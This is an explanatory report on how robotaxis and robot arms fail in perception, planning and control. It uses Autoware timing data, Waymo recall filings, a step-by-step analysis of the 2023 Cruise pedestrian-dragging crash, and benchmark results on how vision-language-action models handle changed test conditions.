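# How Robots and Automated Vehicles Fail in Perception, Planning and Control, and How Often

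## How an embodied system turns sensing into action

An embodied system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions with learned or programmed software, and carries them out physically. Examples include robotaxis, robot arms, drones, underwater vehicles and humanoid robots. Unlike a chatbot, an embodied system acts by moving something, and the movement often cannot be undone.

Much of the public evidence on how these machines fail comes from cars, because makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human driver. The standards body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver is still responsible for the vehicle's safety. A Level 4 system does all the driving and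 handles its own failures within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds for which it is approved. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4.

### A robotaxi approaches a stopped car

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 mph and a car has stopped in its lane some way ahead. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, has public interfaces, so we can name what each layer passes to the next.

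Sensing comes first. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene, while satellite positioning and an inertial unit record the robotaxi's own motion. The output is images and clouds of points, with no objects such as cars identified yet.

Perception reports a stopped car to the planner in three ways. A neural network detects a cluster of points or pixels and returns an object with a position, a size and one of twelve classes, which include "unknown" and "hazard". Autoware's *Perception component design* describes two cruder routes. Obstacle segmentation passes on the points that belong to anything the vehicle must avoid, with no shape or speed attached. It deliberately leaves out grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags. An occupancy grid marks the space hidden behind the car as a blind spot. A claim that "perception missed the car"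 is therefore incomplete until someone has checked all three outputs.

Tracking joins detections over time into a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and type. A track can show whether a car is stopped or moving slowly, which a single camera frame cannot show. Autoware also uses tracks to retain an object when the detector misses it for a moment, so a track may briefly continue without current evidence that the object is still there.

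Localisation runs in parallel and estimates where the robotaxi is. It matches lidar points against a stored map, and a filter combines the matches with the vehicle's motion. According to its ROS Index entry, Autoware's filter predicts the next position at a constant interval and corrects the prediction with each measurement, but ignores any measurement that is too far from the prediction. This rule protects against bad readings, but it can also reject good ones if the filter's prediction has drifted.

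Prediction uses the tracks and the map to give each object that can move several possible future paths, each with a probability. For example, the stopped car will probably stay where it is but may pull out. Autoware counts prediction as part of perception, whereas Tang and colleagues put it under planning, so two teams can classify the same prediction error as failures of different layers.

Planning works from coarse to fine. According to Autoware's *Planning*, it starts with a route (a list of lanes), turns this into a path with speed limits and drivable areas, and ends with a trajectory, which is a sequence of points, each with a position, speed and acceleration. For the stopped car, the trajectory either stops the vehicle behind it or goes around it. Autoware also publishes "planning factors", which record why a planning module stopped, slowed or shifted the vehicle. These are about the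 closest thing in a driving log to an explanation of what the vehicle did.

The controller compares the trajectory with the vehicle's current motion and steering angle, then issues steering and speed commands at fixed intervals. It discards input messages older than a set limit, as the parameters in Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes* show. The commands travel over the vehicle's internal network to the units that move the steering and brakes.

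Fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes Autoware's fallback, the minimal-risk manoeuvre, as an emergency stop that relies on dead reckoning, which works out position from the vehicle's own motion alone. Duplicates of parts of localisation, planning and control are kept ready on both the main computer and a second one, because the fallback has to work when the normal functions do not. A robotaxi may also request remote assistance from a person who answers its queries or suggests a path.

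### How often each layer updates

The layers are not synchronized. Yano and Azumi list the timers in one representative Autoware configuration. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports measurements from a full-size Level 4 vehicle running Autoware, and *ADPerf* (2025) timed Autoware's object detection in a simulator.

| Layer | Rate or time limit | Source |
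|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 42–120 frames a second | He and Shi |
| Lidar | 10 frames a second, 115,200 points each | He and Shi |
| Object detection from lidar | 7.8 results a second on average; 6.8% of lidar frames dropped | *ADPerf* |
| Detection and tracking | timer of 100 ms | Yano and Azumi |
| Matching lidar to the map | 7.5 times a second | He and Shi |
| Localisation chain | deadline of 20 ms | Yano and Azumi |
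| Control | timer of 30 ms | Yano and Azumi |

The table's figures come from different set-ups, none of them a commercial robotaxi fleet, so they give only orders of magnitude. At the listed timer rates, the controller sends about three commands for every new perception result on the stopped car. The planner can recompute at any rate, but its information about that car is no newer than the last perception result.

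A layer can publish ten times a second and still publish old data each time. He and Shi measured a mean delay of 522 ms from perception to decision, of which 369 ms was spent passing messages between programs. At 40 mph a vehicle covers 1.79 m every 100 ms, so the robotaxi travels more than nine metres before its decision reflects what the sensors recorded. A faster way of sharing data in memory cut the delay to 290 ms, which He and Shi calculate would shorten an emergency stop on dry concrete by 4.14 m. Autoware's *Architecture design* treats low latency as nice to have and predictable latency as essential. Engineers can allow for a predictable delay, but the vehicle still travels just as far during it.

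Yano and Azumi argue that timing is a property of the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Every layer can meet its own deadline while the final command still comes too late, and the software may fuse a lidar scan and a camera image from different moments. Timestamps need checking because they may not mark the moment of capture. In He and Shi's set-up, the sensor drivers stamped each frame just before publishing it, so the data were older than their timestamps indicated. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that logging a full stack uses so much of the hardware's capacity that it can disturb the real-time software under study.

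### A robot arm picks up a cup

A conventionally programmed robot arm picking up a cup follows the same order. A camera locates the cup, and software estimates its position and orientation. A planner then picks a grasp and a collision-free path for the arm, and a controller drives the joints along that path while sensors report the joint angles.

Many newer arms replace most of this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot actions. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, describes the cycle. The network receives the images, the instruction ("pick up the cup") and the arm's current state, and returns a chunk of actions for the next several time steps. The arm executes the first few, then the network computes a new chunk from new images. If the cup slides before the new chunk is ready, the arm's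 remaining actions still aim at the old position. The fallback is to stop, backtrack or ask a person for help.

### Three designs and what their logs contain

The robotaxi above has separate modules, and Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists transparency among the benefits of this layout. An investigator can open the log a second before the late braking and check the objects, the track, the predicted paths, the trajectory and the command in order. The first wrong entry narrows the search. The log doesn't show why a detector, itself a neural network, found no car in a point cloud that contained one, and it doesn't always show how uncertain each module was. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about attacks, notes that uncertainty rarely passes explicitly from perception to planning and control. The planner may then be unable to distinguish a detection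 that barely cleared its threshold from a solid one.

A single learned network turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands without separate intermediate outputs. Autoware's *Architecture roadmap* calls this approach promising but notes that safety and explainability need attention. The log contains the input images and the resulting motion. If a robotaxi brakes late for a stopped car, the network may have failed to detect the car or may have misjudged the gap, and the log would look the same either way. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have the same problem.

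*SAFE* found that during failing runs, a VLA's internal features cluster in one region, whatever the task, and trained a small detector on them. Averaged over four simulated set-ups with the OpenVLA and π0 families of models, the detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time on tasks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 74% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. This is a reason to log these features, although they indicate only that a run is going wrong, not why.

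Some systems use a mixed design. Autoware, for example, can run a learned planner that receives objects and positions from separate perception and localisation modules. The log then records the planner's inputs and outputs, but not how the planner produced those outputs.

In the third design, a language model plans above a set of learned skills. Given "clear the table", it might write "find the cup, grasp it, put it in the sink" and call a skill for each step. This log is the easiest to read, and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning in language leaves out force, friction and timing, so a plan that reads correctly can be dangerous to carry out. The written plan records which step the model chose, but not whether the gripper could hold a wet cup. Checking that requires data from the grasping skill, which may itself be a single opaque network. The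 survey argues this point with examples and does not measure how often such plans fail.

### Why feedback matters

In all three designs, the action changes the next input. When the robotaxi steers left, the next camera image comes from further left. Because of this loop, a small error can shrink or grow.

Delayed measurements can make an otherwise stable steering controller unstable. Let *e* be the vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose the controller corrects a fraction *g* of the measured error in each cycle. With fresh measurements, the next error is (1 − *g*)*e*, which shrinks towards zero for any *g* between 0 and 2. If each measurement is one cycle old, the next error is the current error minus *g* times the previous one, and it shrinks towards zero only if *g* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a vehicle has been running 20 cm off centre and its controller overcorrects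 by a fifth (*g* = 1.2). With fresh data, the offset goes to 4 cm on the other side, then to under 1 cm. With stale data, the same controller and starting offset put the vehicle 28 cm off on the other side after two cycles and 38 cm off on the original side after five.

Real systems behave in a similar way. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a learned driving system with its perception slowed below the normal 20 updates a second and delayed by 0.1 seconds. When the vehicle held each command until the next perception result, its driving score collapsed at five updates a second. The score barely changed when the same network had a fast feedback path, which adjusted commands between perception results and took under half a millisecond of computing per cycle. Fast feedback corrects the vehicle's departure from its plan, but it cannot correct for a stopped car that perception never reported. Over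 a long task, such uncorrected errors can build up.

Tests also differ in whether they include this loop. An open-loop test feeds the system a recording and compares its outputs with what the recorded driver did. If the system steers slightly wrong, the next frame still comes from the recorded driver's position, so the consequences never appear. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, either in a simulator or on a track. In the lane-keeping example, an open-loop test would show one slightly excessive steering command, but only a closed-loop test would show the widening swerve that follows.

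### The terms of a failure report

*SAFE* labels a robot arm's run as failed if the robot does not accomplish the task, with no need to mark when the run went wrong. That definition is too narrow for vehicles, since a robotaxi can deliver its passenger and still have driven past a stopped school bus. In this report, failure means either not completing the task or breaching a safety requirement while completing it, whether or not anyone was hurt. A failure pattern is a way of failing whose mechanism recurs across incidents, systems or operators.

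Two reports from 2026 by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how the layers help explain such events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Detection worked, so the fault seems to lie in how the software used the result. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo attributes the defect to giving priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error, "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, which is a perception error. The events may therefore belong to two failure patterns. The form's field for the cause is blank in both reports.

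These documents are recall filings, the Part 573 reports in which a maker describes a safety defect to NHTSA. A disengagement is a much smaller event, a switch from automated to human control during testing that either the system or the person can start. If a test driver brakes for the stopped car, no one can tell from the log whether the robotaxi would have braked on its own, so the number of disengagements depends on the driver's caution as well as on the software. Recall filings are also a limited measure, because they count the vehicles affected rather than the failures per mile.

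A recall of an ADS usually means a software update or a restriction on operation, rather than a return to a garage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recalled "equipment" is Waymo's driving software from before a November 2024 release, which came six months before the filing. To remedy the construction-zone defect, Waymo had put new software on all its driverless freeway vehicles by 29 June 2026, three days before it submitted its report on that defect. It had no final repair for the flooding defect when it filed, but it had narrowed the ODD on the day of the event, using weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads likely to flood. Both kinds of remedy appear again in two filings of 19 November 2026, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.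 Waymo had already finished the update for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, and had taken its vehicles off all US freeways after California barred them from freeways in the state.

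## Tracing a failure to its first cause

When a maker leaves the cause field of a recall filing blank, an investigator has to work the cause out from the vehicle's records. The target is the first causal error, the earliest error in a chain without which the failure would not have occurred. An early error that made no difference to the outcome doesn't qualify, and neither does a late error that only followed from an earlier one. The investigation runs in six steps:

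1. Preserve the logs and video, with their clocks aligned.
2. Build a timeline of what each layer reported and what was really there.
3. Mark the first point at which the software's picture departs from the truth, or its action from the rules.
4. Replay the event with that one error corrected, and see whether the harm still occurs.
5. Record the cause, the condition and the effect separately.
6. Have a second person classify the case without seeing the first person's answer.

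A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how each step works and where it can go wrong. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, throwing her in front of a driverless car in the next lane that belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

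Most of the evidence comes from three documents. The first is Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), NHTSA number 23E086. The second is a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy with California's utilities regulator, attached to a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with officials. The third is *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, in which the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the filed reports and drew harsher conclusions from them.

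### Preserve the records up to the final stop

Within minutes of the collision, Cruise's staff had a 14-second video of it from the car, but the clip ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

Better evidence already existed, including a contractor's photographs from the scene that showed how far the car had moved. A 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. An engineer had already worked out the movement from remote-assistance data and posted it at 3:45 a.m. Cruise first interviewed its remote operators on 10 October. According to the interviewer's notes, which the law firm could not verify, one of them had seen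 and heard the bumps.

The recording has to run until the machine comes to its final stop, because the worst harm may come after the event that triggered the recording. Koopman says the vehicle's configuration and communication logs should also be saved, and found no sign that Cruise had a method for preserving either. Without the exact software and map versions, nobody can replay the event.

Accurate timestamps matter just as much. Exponent lined up nine camera views in one window and timed events from the moment the car touched the pedestrian, to a hundredth of a second for those closest to contact. Some of the decisive steps were less than a tenth of a second apart. Sensor drivers that timestamp data late, like those He and Shi measured, could make such steps appear in the wrong order.

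### Set the software's picture beside the real one

The times below are Exponent's. The speeds at 7.9 and 5.3 seconds before contact are Koopman's readings of Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from contact | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk; car at about 5.5 mph | Has tracked her for 30 seconds; soon predicts that she will cross its lane |
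| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; car at about 13.5 mph | Continues to accelerate |
| −4.8 | She is about to pause in front of the Nissan | Predicted paths fit a collision between her and the Nissan, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; car at 17.6 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's path |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | Nissan carries her, then throws her | Tracks and classifies her only intermittently |
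| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead; car at 18.4 mph | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | Car at 19.1 mph | Detects occupied space ahead; commands braking and steering |
| 0 | Car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | Car stops | Does not accept its position as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | Car pulls forward, reaching 7.7 mph | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | Dragging continues | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault state and a stop |
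| 8.8 | Car comes to rest | Has neither classified nor tracked her since contact |

The side-collision error began when the lidars could detect only one of the pedestrian's legs, raised and bent towards the next lane, because she was lying so close to the bumper. The collision detector works out where an impact occurred from the object's last track rather than by measuring it, and that track placed her beside the car. The software therefore ordered the car to move to the outermost lane and stop there, instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal collision with a person.

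The car was already in the outermost lane. According to Exponent's published analysis, the lane's edge was wrongly labelled in the semantic map, the software's stored map of what each lane and line is for. The analysis reports no error in the car's estimate of its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the needless move partly to a "location error", which an investigator might classify as a localisation fault. A localisation fault would call for work on the position filter, whereas a wrong label calls for correcting the map and checking for similar mistakes elsewhere.

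The car finally stopped because of a wheel-speed mismatch, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. An investigator who saw only the last log entries might conclude that the car had stopped because it detected a person.

### Find the first error that mattered

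This event contains two failures, since the car hit the pedestrian and then dragged her. An analyst has to define which failure is being traced before applying the first-causal-error rule.

The earliest possible cause of the impact is the car's acceleration. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and Koopman notes that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. Yet the prediction behind the acceleration was correct, since she had left the lane before the car arrived. A timeline that only compares what the software perceived and predicted with what happened would miss the acceleration, so the third step also checks actions against the rules.

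The next candidate for the first cause comes 4.8 seconds before contact. The software checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor, but argues that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That seems to conflict with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the car from hitting her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so the software had about two seconds to notice and brake. At its recorded speeds, the car was then about 75 feet from the point of contact, more than three times its stopping distance.

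Exponent may have had a reason that the redactions conceal. In its comparison with human drivers, it allows a person two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and a little over one second to brake, which is too long to avoid the collision. Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard from one part of the event to the next, sometimes judging the car as a superior machine and sometimes as a fallible driver. An investigator should choose the standard before marking errors, because what counts as an error depends on it.

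Applying the rule literally traces the dragging back to the same early moments, since the car would not have dragged her without the impact. That answer is correct but doesn't explain why the car moved off with a person beneath it. Exponent avoided this problem by taking the impact as given and analysing the car's response separately. The earliest wrong output after the impact is the track that placed her beside the car, but Exponent calls the car's decision that it had been in a side collision the root cause and the bad track a contributor to that decision.

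The order of errors can also depend on how investigators date them. The lane edge was mislabelled in the map before the car reached the intersection, so the map error came first if errors are dated by when they arose, but after the side-collision decision if they are dated by when they affected the car's behaviour. Investigators can choose either convention, but must apply the same one to every case if they want to compare counts.

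### Correct one error at a time

Counterfactual replay means running the recorded event through the software again with one value changed. The investigator loads the software and map versions used on the day of the event and first replays the log unaltered to confirm that the failure recurs. The investigator then replaces the erroneous value at the marked moment with the true one, and the software recomputes everything downstream. If the harm no longer occurs, the error was a cause of it.

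If the side-collision decision is corrected, the Cruise car should stay where it first stopped, so replaying the recorded log is enough to test that decision. Correcting the planner five seconds earlier puts the car somewhere else on the road, so that change needs a closed-loop test in a simulator.

In its published work, Exponent mostly inspected the logged perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and calculated stopping distances. For the recall, Cruise reviewed past driving data and simulated comparable situations. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software, but gave no test results to support this. The table below is therefore a reasoned estimate, based on the published accounts, of what each correction would have changed on its own.

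| Single correction | Layer | Impact | Dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk | Planning | Less speed and more room; nobody has calculated whether enough | Avoided if the impact was |
| React to the Nissan's collision | Prediction or planning | Probably avoided by the arithmetic above; Exponent is doubtful | Avoided if the impact was |
| Brake the instant she lands in the lane | Perception and planning | Avoided, according to Exponent | Avoided |
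| Keep the label "pedestrian" on her | Perception | Unclear | Unchanged |
| Give her true position at impact | Perception | Unchanged | Avoided, because the car makes an emergency stop |
| Correct the label on the lane edge | Map | Unchanged | Probably avoided, because the car is already where it should stop |
| Wait for a remote operator before moving | Fallback | Unchanged | Avoided, according to Koopman |

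To avoid hitting her, the software would have had to command braking the moment she landed in the lane, with no time to react. It took about half a second. Exponent accepts that braking within that half-second could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

Correcting the loss of the label "pedestrian" would not have stopped the dragging, even though it looks like the most serious error in the log. The collision software treats anything that isn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, so it responds to an unknown object as it would to a person. The outcome depended on the pedestrian's position. Without checking whether a correct label would have prevented the dragging, an investigator might have sent engineers to improve the classifier and left the cause in place.

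The table also shows the main weakness of the first-causal-error rule, which is that it hides other places where a repair would have worked. Correcting the car's estimate of her position, the lane-edge label or the rule about moving would each probably have kept the car still. Cruise's own summary described the map error as "not a leading cause", and Exponent called it a contributing factor. By the replay test, however, it seems to have mattered as much as the side-collision decision, because the dragging required both. The remedy is to record every correction that would have prevented the harm and mark the earliest as primary, which still gives each event one entry in a count.

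Replaying a failure with one error corrected at a time can also miss errors that contributed to it. Suppose a car made two independent errors, each enough to make it pull forward. Correcting only one would not stop the car, so neither would count as a cause under the rule. When several errors occur close together and no single correction changes the outcome, the investigator should correct them in pairs.

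Some of the most effective changes are to design choices rather than software errors. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation or by keeping a safety driver in the car. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Cruise had designed the car to pull over immediately, and an investigator who looked only for wrong values in the log would miss that choice. Other fallbacks have failed in related ways.

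### Record cause, condition and effect separately

In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) used reports from about 450 deployments of an underwater vehicle to build a taxonomy of failures based on the relationships between causes, conditions and effects. The Cruise dragging can be described in the same way. The cause was the error that replay identified, a track that put the pedestrian in the wrong place. The conditions in which the error arose and mattered were that she was low on the ground, the car's own body hid her from the lidars, and the lane she was in had a mislabelled edge. The effect was that the car moved off and dragged her.

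Recording the cause separately from the effect keeps the severity of an injury from determining how a failure is classified. If the car had lost track of a fallen traffic cone in the same way and pushed it 20 feet, the cause would have been the same, but few people would have looked for it. A manufacturer that classifies failures by harm would leave out the cone and underestimate how often the error occurs.

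A tester needs to know the condition to recreate the failure, and the condition also affects any estimate of frequency. Cruise described the condition as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That figure covers a collision, a badly placed person and a wrong response occurring together. It doesn't measure how often the software loses track of a person close to the bumper, which may happen far more often without harm.

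### Ask someone else to classify it

People often repeat the first classification of a failure without checking it. Twenty minutes after the collision, Cruise's incident team rated it as minor, based on what remote assistance reported, and did not raise it to the top level for well over an hour. The next morning, in notes for a meeting with NHTSA, staff still explained the pullover as the designed response to a "minor collision". A second person may catch a wrong classification if they work only from the logs and write down their own answer before seeing the first.

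The published accounts draw on much the same evidence but assign different causes. Cruise placed the defect in one component, the collision detection subsystem in the fallback layer, and mentioned neither the lost track nor the map. Exponent wrote that it could not assign a single root cause to the whole event. It attributed the impact to the Nissan, and the movement afterwards to the side-collision decision, with perception and the map contributing. Koopman finds fault with almost every layer: planning for accelerating towards the pedestrian, prediction for missing the danger, perception for losing her, and the fallback for moving the car without a check by a person.

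Two weeks after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, which is mainly a question of planning. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), its staff examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and noted that the Cruise car had taken avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed behaviour after a collision and Cruise had shut down. The summary doesn't establish whether the car should have slowed for the pedestrian in the crosswalk.

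Some of these differences reflect who wrote each analysis. Cruise paid for Exponent's, and Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman had no access to the logs, so he worked from the two published reports, and he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Because he and Exponent relied on the same evidence, their agreement on a time or a speed does not independently confirm it.

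Other differences arise because the case is ambiguous. The software predicted paths consistent with a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not use them. Koopman calls this a prediction failure, but someone else could call it a planning failure because the information was available. Such disagreements usually mean that the categories need a sharper boundary, and the two classifiers should write down the rule they settle on so they can apply it to later cases.

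### Classify by layer or by mechanism

Classifying by layer assigns a failure to perception, prediction, planning, control or fallback. The maker can then see which team should make the repair and which logs to open first. This works best within one company, because others may draw the boundaries elsewhere, as Autoware and Tang and colleagues do with prediction. It works poorly for failures that cross layers. In the Cruise case, perception supplied a wrong position, the collision detector used it without a check, and the map removed the last condition that would have kept the car stopped.

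A mechanism describes how the failure happened, in terms that don't depend on the design. The mechanism of the dragging might be "the system lost sight of an object at close range and acted on its last recorded position". The same sentence could describe a robot arm whose gripper hides the cup from the camera. Classifying by mechanism is therefore useful for comparing systems, designing tests, and checking whether a new incident repeats an old one. It is also often the only choice for a single learned network, which has no separate perception, planning and control layers to trace the failure to. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) uses classes such as temporal drift and execution slips for robot arms.

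Establishing the mechanism of a failure takes more evidence than assigning it to a layer, because several mechanisms can produce the same final movement and telling them apart requires the logs and a replay. Assigning a layer from a short public document is easier but more likely to be wrong. Anyone who classified the Cruise dragging incident from the recall filing alone would record it only as a fallback failure, and would have no reason to test whether the vehicle loses track of people near its bumper or to look for other mislabelled lanes.

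## Testing for situations unlike the training data

After investigators identify the condition behind a failure, such as a person lying low against the bumper, testers need to know whether the training data contained anything like it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training or test data and those it encounters in use. Such a shift makes past success weak evidence that the system will succeed again, though it doesn't guarantee failure.

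### Four kinds of shift

Let *s* be the situation around the machine, *x* what its sensors record and *y* the correct response. The training data follow one probability distribution over these, P(*s*, *x*, *y*), and the machine in use meets another, Q(*s*, *x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that P ≠ Q. If the correct response depends on the situation and not on how it happens to look, each distribution splits into three factors:

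P(*s*, *x*, *y*) = P(*s*) × P(*x* given *s*) × P(*y* given *s*)

P(*s*) changes when known situations become more or less common. For example, a robotaxi fleet that expands to a rainier city encounters flooded roads more often, although they look the same as before. P(*x* given *s*) changes when the same situation looks different, as when low sun washes out the image of a stopped car. Training on simulated images can cause the same kind of shift. P(*y* given *s*) changes when the correct response changes. If a warehouse starts shelving red crates on the left instead of the right, the same camera image requires a different movement. The system's own actions can also change P(*s*). If a robot arm knocks a cup sideways, the cup ends up where no demonstrator ever left one, and such mistakes can compound.

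To tell these kinds of change apart, an analyst can sort a fleet's logged runs by situation and compute a failure rate for each. If those rates hold steady while the overall rate rises, the mix of situations has changed. If the rate within one situation rises and the software is the same, the analyst should compare the logged objects with the video. If the logged objects are wrong, that suggests a change in how things look. If they are right but the vehicle or robot then acted wrongly, that suggests the correct response has changed. A single learned network logs no objects, so its testers have to run experiments to distinguish the kinds of change.

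### How the mix of situations changes the total

Suppose a system fails in 0.01% of ordinary situations and 5% of unusual ones. If a share *u* of situations is unusual, the overall failure rate is (1 − *u*) × 0.01% + *u* × 5%. When *u* is 1%, the rate is 0.0099% + 0.05%, or about 0.060%. When *u* is 2%, it is 0.0098% + 0.1%, or about 0.110%. Failures rise from roughly 600 to 1,100 per million situations even though the software hasn't changed. A maker who tracks only the overall rate might wrongly attribute the increase to the latest software update.

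Even with the original mix of situations, unusual ones produce about five in six of the failures, so eliminating every failure in ordinary driving would remove only about a sixth of the total. Halving the failure rate in unusual situations would fully offset the effect of the changed mix.

Random testing finds these failures slowly. A thousand situations drawn in the original proportions would include about ten unusual ones and, on average, 0.5 failures among them. Testers therefore create unusual situations on purpose. This lets them estimate the failure rate in unusual situations, here 5%, but they still need records from real use to estimate the share of situations that are unusual, here 1%.

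### Changing one thing at a time

The most systematic tests of this kind run VLAs in simulation. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the better models succeed more than 94% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants. *DIVA* (2026) describes its official protocol, in which a model trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

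The table gives success rates in per cent. The first three columns of results come from Fei and colleagues. For OpenVLA-OFT, the table shows the version trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, before and after further training on varied scenes. The last column gives results for MCF-Proto, a newer design from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What testers changed | Variants | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | MCF-Proto |
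|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background textures | 1,076 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

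Each figure is based on more than a thousand attempts, so chance accounts for about three percentage points at most. But each variant was tried only once, so we can't tell whether it fails every time or only occasionally. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which fits turning the camera by 2°, but they also moved it to as much as twice its normal distance. The camera row therefore averages small shifts with changes that amount to a different installation.

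In follow-up tests, several models coped well when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but success dropped sharply when the researchers moved the target, which suggests that the models had memorised target positions. The models tolerated lighting changes largely because of the camera on the arm's wrist. With the main camera blacked out and the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

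Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 repeated trials of OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes to the test conditions, and success was consistently lower than it would be if the two changes acted independently. If one change leaves 60% of a model's successes and another leaves 80%, for example, independent effects would leave 48% under both. A robot that passes separate tests with a moved camera and a noisy image may therefore still fail when both occur together.

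Scores have risen quickly since. The best overall result among the models Fei and colleagues tested without extra training was 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world action model, which is similar to a VLA but also learns to predict how the scene will change. It succeeds in 96.2% of trials with changed starting poses but only 60.9% with changed cameras, where its best competitor reaches 75.8%. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handles rewording well but scores only 9.8% under camera changes. The overall score can hide such a weakness, which might be acceptable in a factory with a fixed camera but not for a robot that moves between rooms.

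Models fail more often when objects are hidden, even if the camera is unchanged. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 tasks by placing an extra object between the main camera and the target or its destination. They replayed the original demonstration in each scene and kept only the scenes where it still worked, so failures can't be due to impossible tasks. With only the main camera and 500 attempts per group of tasks, the success rates of five existing models fell by 31 to 52 percentage points. OpenVLA fell from 92.7% to 40.7%. Removing the wrist camera lowered success rates by 2 to 8 points in ordinary scenes and 22 to 46 points in obstructed ones, so a test with everything in view would have understated how much the models depended on it.

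Evidence from physical robots is coarser. According to *SAFE*, VLAs in published evaluations succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks from their training and 30–60% of the time on new ones. A new task usually changes the objects, the layout and the wording together, so the drop can't be attributed to one cause. In the paper's own trials, which covered 13 tasks on a Franka arm, the experimenters collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. That balance helps in training a failure detector, but it means the trials can't be used to estimate how often the arm fails.

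### When changing the instruction barely changes the behaviour

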